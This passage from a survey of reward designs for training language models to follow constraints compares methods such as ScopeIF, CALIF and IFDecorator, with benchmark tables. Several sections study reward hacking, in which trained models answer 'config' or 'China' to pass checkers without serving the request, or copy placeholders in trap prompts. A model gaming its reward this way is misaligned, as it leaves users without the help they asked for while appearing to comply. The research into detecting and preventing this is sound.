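The paper's experiments used two small models trained on 3,000 prompts, each with one to six hard constraints. The table shows all-constraints accuracy with eight answers per group. The paper's own test has 500 prompts, built in much the same way as the training data.

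| Training | Gemma-2-2B, own test | IFEval | FollowBench | Llama-3.2-3B, own test | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 45.1% | 52.9% | 20.8% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| GRPO | 29.0% | 62.4% | 53.2% | 24.8% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| With anchor and curve | 33.4% | 64.3% | 59.7% | 25.4% | 60.4% | 59.2% |
| With all three parts | 32.8% | 64.1% | 57.4% | 25.2% | 59.8% | 59.1% |

The gains are clear for Gemma but small for Llama. Adding varied temperatures to the other two parts lowered all six scores slightly. With four answers per group, adding them raised all six scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points. This makes sense because four answers are more likely than eight to earn identical rewards.

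The benefit was largest on long lists of constraints. With five constraints, the version with the anchor and the curve met all of them on roughly 20% of prompts, compared with about 12% for GRPO. The test has 500 prompts spread over six list lengths, so this difference is probably about ten answers.

The models improved most on constraints on format, punctuation, length and how an answer starts or ends, with close to perfect scores on some of these. They improved little on constraints on which language to use. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues conclude that checkable rewards correct failures to follow instructions but do not add missing knowledge.

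### Scoring how badly an answer misses

Both the pass-rate reward and POLPO treat a constraint as either met or missed. Answers of 42 and 200 words both fail a 40-word limit, although the first is much closer. Binary scoring loses more information when a constraint applies to many parts of an answer. For example, a model asked to keep every sentence under 12 words may do so in nine out of ten sentences and get no credit for that constraint.

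*ScopeIF* therefore describes each constraint by the part of the answer it governs, what it measures there and the permitted range. The method scores each violation as:

score = exp(−3 · distance from the permitted range / scale)

The scale makes different kinds of violations comparable. If the scale for a 40-word limit is 40, an answer of 50 words scores 0.47 and one of 80 words scores 0.05. When a constraint applies to several parts of an answer, such as every sentence, the method takes the geometric mean of the parts' scores.

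A simple average of these scores would create a new problem. With four constraints, an answer that meets two and narrowly misses two, scoring 0.9 on each, would average 0.95. An answer that meets three and misses the fourth badly would average about 0.76. A model could then do better by nearly meeting everything than by meeting more constraints outright. *ScopeIF* prevents this with the following reward:

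reward = (constraints met + mean score of the missed ones) / number of constraints

The mean score of the missed constraints is always below 1, so near misses can never count as much as meeting one more constraint. In the example, the first answer now gets 0.73 and the second 0.76.

The reward requires measured values as well as verdicts on whether each constraint is met. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, writes a small program for each answer to count the relevant elements, then reports the measured values. On 5,350 human-labelled constraints, its verdicts were correct 93.5% of the time, versus 92.3% for the same judge without programs and 86.0% for rule-based checking.

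The next table compares the rewards using the same training data and judge. It shows all-constraints accuracy, using the strict variants of IFEval and IFBench.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B, own test | IFEval | IFBench | Qwen3-8B, own test | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2% | 81.7% | 29.7% | 7.2% | 85.0% | 31.0% |
| All-pass | 10.5% | 85.4% | 47.7% | 14.2% | 87.1% | 45.7% |
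| Pass-rate | 12.8% | 85.8% | 48.0% | 17.7% | 88.4% | 51.0% |
| Graded, simple average | 14.1% | 87.2% | 48.0% | 16.0% | 88.4% | 50.3% |
| Graded, full passes worth more | 15.3% | 88.2% | 49.7% | 19.6% | 90.4% | 53.7% |

Credit for near misses helped consistently only when a full pass was worth more. Qwen3-8B did no better with the simple average than with the pass-rate reward on any of these tests. With the full method, both models scored about two points higher than with the pass-rate reward on most of the tests. The advantage was small for constraints on the whole answer and larger for constraints on particular parts of it.

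The training data seem to have mattered more than the grading. Qwen3-4B reached 42.3% on IFBench after training with the VerIF method and data, and 48.0% with the new data and an ordinary pass-rate reward. Grading added another 1.7 points, or five test prompts. Scores were still rising when training ended, so grading may mainly have made learning faster.

### Paying more for rarely met constraints

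Zhang and colleagues, who replicated the IF-RLVR recipe, replace its summed reward with Scarcity-Aware Rewards, in which a constraint is worth more when fewer answers in the group meet it. For each constraint an answer meets, the answer receives 1 minus the share of the group that also meets that constraint. Its reward is the sum of these values divided by the number of constraints.

All four answers from the previous section kept to the word limit, so meeting it adds no reward. A and D included "scattering", which adds 0.5, and only B had three sentences, which adds 0.75. Dividing by three gives B a reward of 0.25, A and D 0.17 each, and C 0. Under the pass-rate reward, A, B and D had equal scores.

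Rewards can favour weak constraints because improving the constraint a model meets less often raises the rate of meeting both by more than improving the other by the same number of points, if the two are independent. For example, a model that meets one constraint 90% of the time and the other 46% of the time meets both 41% of the time. If it meets each 68% of the time, the average is the same but it meets both 46% of the time.

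A second part of the reward is for meeting constraints that are hard to meet together. For each pair of constraints, the method divides the number of answers that meet both by the number that meet the less often met constraint, then subtracts this ratio from 1. If eight of 16 answers meet each constraint but only two meet both, the ratio is 0.25 and the pair's score is 0.75. The method averages the scores of all the pairs that an answer meets and multiplies the result by 2.

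Because of this averaging, the formula as printed can rank an incomplete answer above a complete one. Suppose four answers to the sky prompt meet the following hard constraints:

- all three
- the word limit and "scattering"
- only the word limit
- only "scattering"

The second answer scores 0.83 and the first only 0.64. Only one pair of constraints, the word limit and "scattering", has a nonzero reward. The second answer receives that reward in full, while the first has it averaged with the zero rewards of two other pairs. Summing the pair rewards instead of averaging them would remove this problem.

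Even so, the method worked well in practice. Zhang and colleagues applied it after a short round of SFT on difficult constraints. The table gives scores on the loose variants of IFEval and IFBench.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, IFEval | IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 86.8% | 41.1% | 91.1% | 42.4% |
| SFT, then summed reward | 90.0% | 43.1% | 92.6% | 48.4% |
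| SFT, then scarcity reward | 90.7% | 50.1% | 94.0% | 52.6% |

Changing the reward added seven and four points on IFBench but only about one point on IFEval. The benefit appeared mainly on new constraint types, which is encouraging for generalisation. Even when it did not reward pairs, the scarcity reward clearly beat the summed reward after the same SFT. The main comparison has no run that uses the scarcity reward without SFT, so the improvement may depend on the SFT stage.

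GDPO also gives more weight to rare successes, yet it did no better than the pass-rate reward in the tests by Yamashita and colleagues. Those tests used only familiar constraint types, on which the scarcity reward also gained little. When nearly every answer meets a constraint, GDPO strongly penalises the one answer that misses it, while the scarcity reward adds almost nothing for meeting it.

No weighting helps with a constraint the model never meets. One category of training constraints stayed at 0% under every method. Zhang and colleagues suggest it contains tasks that are too hard, such as copying the text between two character positions.

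### Matching the reward to the starting model

The FizzBuzz task gives the clearest evidence of how the best way to combine rewards depends on a model's starting ability. Yamashita and colleagues varied the number of possible divisors, which changes the model's chance of writing a correct program before training. The last three columns show how many of five runs reached 90%.

| Largest divisor | Chance of a correct program at the start | All-pass | Pass-rate | POLPO |
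|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 37,000 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 | 1 in 330,000 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The all-pass reward worked as long as the learner found an occasional full success among its 512,000 programs. Partial credit became essential when it was unlikely to find even one. But partial credit is not always the safer choice, since one of the pass-rate runs failed on the easiest version, where every all-pass run succeeded.

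When full successes are common, the choice between the pass-rate and all-pass rewards matters little. In a code-generation study, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward. By the end, training with the pass-rate reward gave only slightly better results than the all-pass reward when the model had one attempt per problem, and worse results when it had many. The two rewards led to different outcomes on only 97 training problems. The IF-RLVR data gave a similar result for constraints.

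The all-pass reward is therefore a reasonable default if the model fully succeeds on a fair share of its prompts, especially when a well-formatted wrong answer is worthless. If most groups contain no full success, it is better to start with partial credit. Developers should then track each constraint separately, since the average can be high even if the model never learns one of them. If the model learns one constraint more slowly than the others, POLPO or a scarcity reward may help. If the model almost never meets that constraint, a few example answers are probably more useful than a different reward.

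The evidence for this advice is limited. Only the POLPO experiments on FizzBuzz, MBPP, IF-RLVR data and MulDimIF report the variation between runs, and many of the differences in the other studies come from only a few test prompts. The largest model in any of these comparisons has eight billion parameters. Larger models succeed more often before training, so the choice of reward may matter less for them on short lists of constraints, though perhaps not on long ones. The newer methods have mostly been compared with simple baselines, not with each other. POLPO's instruction tests used constraint types from its training data, so they don't show whether its advantage extends to new types.

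## Studies of response quality after training on constraints

A checker tests only its own constraint, so an answer can earn full reward without addressing the request. If the sky prompt had only its three hard constraints, "Scattering. Scattering. Scattering." would meet them all. Several studies have therefore also measured *response quality*, or how well an answer serves the request, apart from the constraints. They mostly rely on judges for this and find that training on checkers alone tends to lower response quality.

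### The decline in the IF-RLVR study

An early sign came from the IF-RLVR experiments, in which Pyatkin and colleagues tested their main model, Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO, on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. The last row of the table shows a remedy they tried.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
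| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| IF-RLVR with a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, though the paper calls the harm slight. Few AlpacaEval requests have constraints like those used in training, so the model had also become worse at ordinary requests. Its scores on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 2.3 points, which suggests that the damage was mainly to open-ended answers.

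Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts while showing it the request without the constraints. Ratings on both benchmarks were lower after training. In one extreme case, the prompt posed a pricing problem about a flower shop and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted sections. The model ignored the problem and repeated the keywords in bold.

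Their remedy adds a *reward model*, which is trained on preferences between answers and scores each answer as a whole. If an answer meets at least one constraint, its reward rises by 1 when this score is above 7 and falls by 0.5 otherwise. When each constraint is worth 1, scoring above 7 rather than 7 or lower counts as much as meeting one and a half constraints. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The run also used 8 answers per prompt instead of 16, so the reward model may not account for the whole difference.

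### Thin answers from released models

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues first ran leading models on IFBench and had three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate how well each answer served the request, from 1 to 10. Models with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality ratings.

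All the models that Yoon and colleagues compared did well when they received the request alone, so this result was not due to some models being worse at the requests themselves. Adding the constraint lowered their ratings, and the largest drops were among the models with the highest constraint scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, averaged 9.33 for quality on one request. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but averaged 2.00 for quality.

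Models from different developers differ in many ways, so this pattern can't show that training on constraints caused the thin answers. OLMo 3, an open family of models, allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints and received lower quality ratings. But OLMo 3's RLVR stage also included other tasks, which may have affected its answers too.

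### The same training in five settings

In a controlled test, Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking, and the Tülu model that Pyatkin and colleagues had used. They trained with GRPO on the IF-RLVR data, using the pass-rate reward. The table shows IFBench averages over these five settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. CALIF is the remedy they propose.

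| Training | All-constraints accuracy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

IF-RLVR lowered quality in every setting. The drop was largest for IFBench's constraints on individual words, where accuracy also rose most and answers became much shorter. For example, when asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times, the IF-RLVR model answered only "config".

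The largest gain that Pyatkin and colleagues reported on held-out constraints, from 7.0% to 48.1%, was in the same category. A very short answer easily satisfies a limit on repeated words, whether or not the model was trained on that rule. Part of the gain may therefore come from writing shorter answers rather than from a general skill at following constraints.

### How CALIF changes the reward

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y:

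p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer. The first factor in the numerator represents whether the answer meets the constraints, which the checkers measure. The second factor, which IF-RLVR leaves out, is how probable the answer would be if the user had sent the request alone. This probability is low for a reply like "Config" when the user wants a function explained.

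The obvious fix is to reward answers for being probable, but this encourages repetition, since a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. CALIF instead sets a lower and an upper limit for each prompt:

1. Before training, the model writes one answer to the full prompt and another to the request alone.
2. A frozen copy of the model calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given only the request. The first answer sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper limit.
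3. During training, the frozen copy makes the same calculation for each new answer.

The reward then depends on where the new answer falls:

- **Below the lower limit**, it is the pass rate, as in ordinary training.
- **Between the limits**, it is the pass rate plus 0.1, if the answer meets at least one constraint.
- **Above the upper limit**, it is 0.

If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, no answer gets the bonus. Answers up to the upper limit earn their pass rate, and the rest earn 0.

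Suppose the limits for the sky prompt are −1.5 and −0.6, where values closer to 0 mean more predictable text. With its three hard constraints, four answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Constraints met | Average log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear explanation in three sentences | 3 of 3 | −1.2 | 1.10 |
| "Scattering. Scattering. Scattering." | 3 of 3 | −5.0 | 1.00 |
| A clear explanation in four sentences | 2 of 3 | −1.0 | 0.77 |
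| One phrase repeated until the word limit | 1 of 3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The empty answer still gets a higher reward than the clear explanation with one sentence too many. The training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, and the bonus is too small to make up for missing one. Below the upper limit, CALIF therefore gives the more natural answer a higher reward only when two answers meet the same number of constraints.

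Even so, this small preference was enough to keep quality near its starting level at every bonus size Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1. GRPO's normalisation may explain why the bonus's size matters so little. When every answer in a group has the same pass rate, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference.

### What CALIF gives up

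CALIF raised constraint accuracy by 7.7 points, less than half of IF-RLVR's 18-point gain. Some of that difference may matter little, because IF-RLVR's score includes answers like "config". The paper doesn't report how many answers both met the constraints and served the request well, so it is unclear which method produced more useful answers overall.

GPT-5.6 Sol compared the quality of the two methods' answers to each IFBench prompt, in both orders. CALIF won 1,065 comparisons, lost 222 and tied 213. These results don't show how a user should weigh quality against the constraints that CALIF misses.

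The next table shows what happened to Qwen3-1.7B, without thinking, when Yoon and colleagues changed the reward.

| Reward | All-constraints accuracy | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Bonus for probability, no limits | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
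| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Both limits contribute, but in this model most of the effect comes from the lower one. Without it, the bonus also goes to improbable answers, and the result is much the same as with ordinary IF-RLVR.

A more familiar way to limit drift is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting version. With a strong enough penalty, IF-RLVR also returned quality to 3.98, but its accuracy was only 23.0%, less than one percentage point above the untrained model's. CALIF therefore does more than limit how much the model changes.

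Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with a judge that awards the same bonus to answers it rates above average. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the Tülu model reached 26.9% accuracy and a quality of 5.43, compared with 29.8% and 5.23 for CALIF. Qwen3-4B with thinking also had slightly higher quality and about two points less accuracy with the judge than with CALIF. The judge used the same prompt in training as in the quality test, which gives the models trained with it an advantage on quality. CALIF also takes less compute, because it needs no judge and adds at most one pass through the frozen copy for each answer.

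The reward model that Pyatkin and colleagues added brought the same Tülu model to a similar IFBench score, 30%. So far, every remedy that preserves this model's quality has kept only a small part of its IFBench gain. But CALIF also improved most scores on rubric-based benchmarks, so it did more than limit the models' gains.

### Requiring the answer to fulfil the user's intent

Under both CALIF and the reward model, an answer that ignores the request can keep most of its reward. Such an answer gets no reward under IFDecorator, which Guo, Liang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind RECAST, described in *IFDECORATOR* (August 2025). A judge called IntentCheck identifies what the user wants and checks whether the answer provides it. The reward is 1 if the answer passes this test, every program check and every soft constraint, and 0 otherwise.

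The method also selects its training prompts. A language model adds constraints to a request, and another model answers the resulting prompt several times. A prompt stays only if an intermediate share of the answers pass, which removes prompts that are too easy, too hard or self-contradictory. This produced 3,625 training prompts.

To detect reward hacking, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts that invite a shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a model takes the shortcut if it copies the placeholder. Other shortcuts include dummy list items and meaningless repetition. The *hack rate* is the share of trap prompts on which the answer matches at least one known shortcut. The reward isn't computed on these prompts, so training doesn't teach the model to evade them.

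Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck cut the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. When they trained with program checks alone, the rate rose as high as 65.7%. A mild penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent hacking. A judge with 7 billion parameters reduced hacking almost as much as one with 32 billion.

A version without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any model trained with the full method, but it often engaged in reward hacking. With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval and from 52.0% to 56.1% on FollowBench, while its average over 12 tests of general ability stayed at about 67%. When the model acted as its own judge, that average fell by about two points.

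The hack rate measures less than response quality because it only counts shortcuts that someone has thought of. An answer such as "config" might match none of its patterns. On MT-Bench-101, where a judge rates conversations, Qwen2.5-7B's score barely changed (8.39 before and 8.42 after), which suggests that the method didn't do much harm to ordinary answers. But these conversations don't test quality under added constraints, where Yoon and colleagues found the problem.

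### Making the content part of the constraints

LIFT, the document-writing task whose curriculum results appeared earlier, turns a request into constraints on the sections of an outline. For a document on the ice hockey world championships, the history section must explain the tournament's origins and significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be written in German. Programs check the last two requirements, and a judge that sees only that section checks the others.

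Goldstein and colleagues assign 10% of the reward to following the outline and 90% to everything else. They write that a document with correct formatting but no meaningful content would earn almost nothing. Their formula is less strict, because the 90% also covers requirements such as language and word counts. In the hockey section, a meaningless German text that uses "tournament" three times would meet two of the four constraints. If every section were like this, the document would earn about 0.55. Training still strongly encourages meaningful content, because the rest of the reward depends on it.

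They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on either this data (LIFT-Train) or IFTrain, the constraint data from Pyatkin and colleagues.

| Test | Before | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

With IFTrain, the median answer to held-out training prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38% of all answers had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history about China's 1911 revolution with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and earned full reward.

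In this run, an answer earned almost no reward unless it met every constraint, whereas Yoon and colleagues rewarded each constraint met. Response quality collapsed under both rules, so how the checks were combined is probably not the main cause.

The LIFT-Train model never produced short answers with high rewards, but its prompts ask for whole documents with several sections, which no answer of under 30 words could provide. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on prompts without outlines, closer in form to IFTrain, and again report no collapse in length. They point out that the topics still differ between the two datasets, but this result makes it more likely that the content requirements prevented the collapse.

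LIFT-Train did little for other kinds of constraint, gaining less than one point on each of IFBench and two broader tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench. It therefore avoids the damage from IFTrain without providing the same benefit. Its large gain on LIFT's own test was measured on prompts generated by the same program as its training prompts.

The content requirements are also only as reliable as the judge. On 305 cases with human labels, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 sections that people had rejected. It accepted 68 when it saw the whole document instead of the relevant section. Tying constraints to sections therefore makes judging more accurate, but a model could still earn reward for much weak content.

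### When a thin answer is what the user asked for

Some constraints limit how good an answer can be. A tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice will be poor however well the model writes, and a user who asks for 40 words doesn't want depth. The judge in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues is instructed to consider depth and creativity, but it rates the answer against the request alone, without the constraints. It can therefore mark down an answer for being as brief as the user wanted.

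This explains at most part of the decline. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts on which the model met the constraints both before and after training. Quality on these prompts fell by 1.26 points with IF-RLVR and was unchanged with CALIF. The constraints can't have forced this drop, because the untrained model had met them with better answers. In the Python example, it had explained the function in three sentences without breaking the limit on repeated words.

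On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with IF-RLVR and 0.28 with CALIF. The objection has more force here because IF-RLVR succeeded on more prompts, presumably including harder ones, and some of those may allow only a poor answer. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench by hand to remove cases where a model could satisfy only the request or the constraint, but milder conflicts remain. For example, one rule requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

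Answers can also be less thorough when a constraint is trivial. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 requests and added rules such as avoiding commas or the word "the". In side-by-side comparisons, a judge rated the constrained answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive on average. For three of the models, the constrained answers kept only about half of the facts in the unconstrained ones.

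When the models first answered freely and then rewrote the result to fit the rule, Llama-3.1-8B kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when it had the rule from the start. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 13%. The rewriting prompt, unlike the ordinary one, included an instruction to stay comprehensive, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of working in two steps. Still, it shows that the models could write much fuller answers under the same rule.

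A drop in quality after adding a constraint, such as the one in the leading models, need not come from reinforcement learning on checkers. General instruction training can apparently cause it too, since models without that training showed no consistent drop. IF-RLVR then makes the drop worse, and CALIF doesn't remove it, because its lower limit comes from the starting model's own constrained answer.

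### Whether the judges simply prefer longer answers

The quality scores in both IF-RLVR studies come from judges, and judges tend to favour long answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of the pairs where it picked a winner but people rated a tie. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that longer medical answers generally received better scores, even among answers to the same question. IF-RLVR cut the average length of Qwen3-1.7B's answers by more than two thirds, so this bias probably explains part of the model's lower rating.

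Length can't fully explain the quality scores. The uncapped probability bonus more than tripled the length of the answers, but they received the lowest quality score of any version, 1.91, because they were repetitive. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that all five judges it tested could recognise a more complete answer, and that one of them, Claude, marked down filler.

Human raters also found a drop in quality, although the models they rated had not had this training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had ten people compare 960 pairs of answers without knowing which had been written under a constraint. Comprehensiveness fell by 17% to 47%, depending on the model, about as much as the judges had found. Ratings for content, such as coverage and helpfulness, fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as those for verbosity and readability, so the raters were not just reacting to length.

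Judges can also understate the loss in quality when they score answers one at a time. In the same study, the measured drop was only 3.5% with this method, but 23% when the same judge saw the two answers side by side. Yoon and colleagues scored answers one at a time in their main test and still found that IF-RLVR lowered quality by about a third.

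## Tests on requirements that no program can check

IFBench tests new types of constraint, but a program can still check every type. A model could do well on it by getting better at one broad skill, controlling features of a text that a program can count or match. Tone, relevance and required content call for a different skill, because whether an answer meets these requirements depends on its meaning. The same is true of a condition that a user set several turns earlier, such as keeping a karaoke playlist suitable for families. Thin answers such as "config" also do worse on these requirements.

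Researchers test such requirements with a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one prompt. Each criterion is a question that a judge can answer with yes or no.

### AdvancedIF as a benchmark

For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta had experts write both the prompts and the rubrics for 1,645 conversations. (They are not the He and colleagues who corrected a weak model's answers.) In the last of the benchmark's three parts, many of the instructions are in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before a conversation.

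| Part | Conversations | Average criteria | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single-turn requests | 402 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier turns | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed. The judge, o3-mini, checks each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, passed 77.9% of the time.

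Rubrics contain hard constraints too. One rubric in the paper, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, has criteria for recommending five to eight hikes and for giving times in a set format. A program could check both. A higher rubric score therefore doesn't prove that a model has improved on soft constraints, and separate scores for hard and soft constraints are more informative.

### Models trained only with checkers

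In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon and colleagues also tested their models on the single-turn part of AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. They had trained the models with either IF-RLVR or CALIF, which adds a bonus for answers that remain plausible replies to the request alone. Both methods used only constraints that a program can check.

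The three benchmarks give nine measures, so the five model settings allow 45 comparisons with the starting models. IF-RLVR models scored higher than their starting model in 14 of these comparisons, and CALIF models in 40. The table shows the share of prompts on which the models met every criterion.

| Model | AdvancedIF, before | IF-RLVR | CALIF | FollowBench, before | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
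| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1% | 12.4% | 19.3% | 53.8% | 48.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 23.9% | 23.6% | 26.5% | 58.7% | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 29.0% | 34.1% | 64.7% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 41.1% | 44.6% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7% | 28.4% | 32.9% | 65.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% |

Without thinking, Qwen3-1.7B passed about 23 fewer of AdvancedIF's 402 single-turn prompts after IF-RLVR. With thinking, it passed only one fewer, and Qwen3-4B improved on every AdvancedIF and FollowBench measure. IF-RLVR came out ahead in 9 of the 18 comparisons with thinking and 5 of the 27 without. A model that reasons first may be better at fitting a full answer around a constraint. However, the runs with thinking also used a higher learning rate and allowed longer responses, so thinking may not be the only cause.

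ComplexBench separates its criteria by kind. These are averages over the five settings, calculated from the paper's results:

| Kind of criterion | Before | IF-RLVR | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 53.4% | 56.0% | 54.4% |
| Word use | 61.3% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Meaning | 61.1% | 57.2% | 63.9% |
| Usefulness and factual accuracy | 57.7% | 51.4% | 57.6% |

The gains from IF-RLVR were limited to format and length requirements, the kind closest to its training constraints. Scores on the other three kinds fell in all five settings. The LIFT experiments had similarly shown small declines on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench after training on IFTrain.

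CALIF used the same prompts and checkers, yet it raised the score for meaning by 1.4 to 4.0 points in every setting, while usefulness hardly changed. Practice on checkable constraints may therefore help with other requirements as long as the model keeps writing full answers. But the bonus alone could also have produced the gains in meaning, and Yoon and colleagues have no run that tests this.

The count of 40 out of 45 makes the result look more certain than it is. Three of the nine measures summarise the same FollowBench answers in different ways, and some of the wins are smaller than the variation between repeated tests. On format, for example, CALIF raised Qwen3-1.7B from 50.7% to 50.9%. The gains of one to five points on AdvancedIF are more convincing. The paper names the judge for its response-quality scores but not for these three benchmarks.

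Yoon and colleagues replaced CALIF's likelihood test with Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge of overall quality. The two models trained this way met all the constraints on fewer FollowBench prompts than they had before training. A single quality score therefore seems a poor substitute for checking each requirement.

### Training on expert-style rubrics

He and colleagues also train on rubrics, with a method called Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). VerIF had already used a judge for soft constraints, but it gave one verdict on all of them together. RIFL's judge rules on each criterion separately. Having experts write a rubric for every training prompt would be too expensive, so the method trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them:

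1. A version of Llama 4 Maverick learns to write rubrics from several thousand expert examples. Its agreement with the experts' criteria rises from 0.639 to 0.790 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect.
2. Another version learns to judge. It first imitates experts' verdicts and explanations on about 5,000 prompts, then trains with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward for each verdict that matches the expert's. Its F1 score rises from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.
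3. The model in training answers prompts written by people. It earns 1 if the judge accepts every criterion and 0 otherwise.

This training raised Llama 4 Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. The largest gain was on system prompts, from 42.4% to 51.5%. However, the data company Surge AI supplied both the training prompts and the benchmark, so the two probably resemble each other. On MultiChallenge, an outside test of longer conversations, the score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, a gain of about eight of its 273 prompts. The IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%.

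He and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of criteria met, which gave an AdvancedIF average of only 53.6%. They suggest that errors in individual verdicts add noise to this reward. The result is weak evidence against partial credit, because the detailed scores are strange. With partial credit, the model scored eight points higher than the all-pass version on instructions carried over from earlier turns, but 11 points lower than the untrained model on single-turn requests. The paper also reports an average of 55.7% for a reward that mixes both rules, although the three scores behind it average 52.8%.

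### Checklists written by a model

Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF) needs no expert rubrics. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 130,000 requests from WildChat, so the training prompts are real user requests, with no constraints added afterwards.

Four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes first answer the request. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then reads their answers, writes a checklist of ways an answer could fail, and gives each item an importance from 0 to 100. Asking a model for a checklist without showing it any answers worked less well. Training on checklists made that way gave a FollowBench score of 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full method, although InFoBench scores were about equal.

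The student model writes two answers to each request. For each checklist item, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grades an answer from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such grades to reduce noise. If a program can check the item exactly, its verdict counts as 0 or 100 and is averaged with the judge's grade. The answer's total is then:

score = Σ (importance · grade) / Σ importance

Suppose the checklist for the sky prompt has three items, and two answers receive these grades:

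| Item | Importance | Four-sentence answer | Three-sentence answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the sky is blue | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| Suits a six-year-old | 80 | 95 | 60 |
| Has exactly three sentences | 60 | 35 | 95 |

For the last item, the judge gave the four-sentence answer 70 and the program gave it 0, for an average of 35. The totals are 77.9 and 79.2, so the second answer wins narrowly. Here a better tone almost made up for a broken hard constraint, and with slightly different weights it would have. The answer with the higher total becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair. RLCF keeps only the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one item.

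The next table compares this with other ways of choosing the preferred answer. The student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The IFEval (loose variant) and FollowBench scores are the share of answers that meet every constraint, and the InFoBench score is the share of criteria met. The Arena-Hard score is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's on ordinary requests.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard |
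|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.0% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 51.3% |
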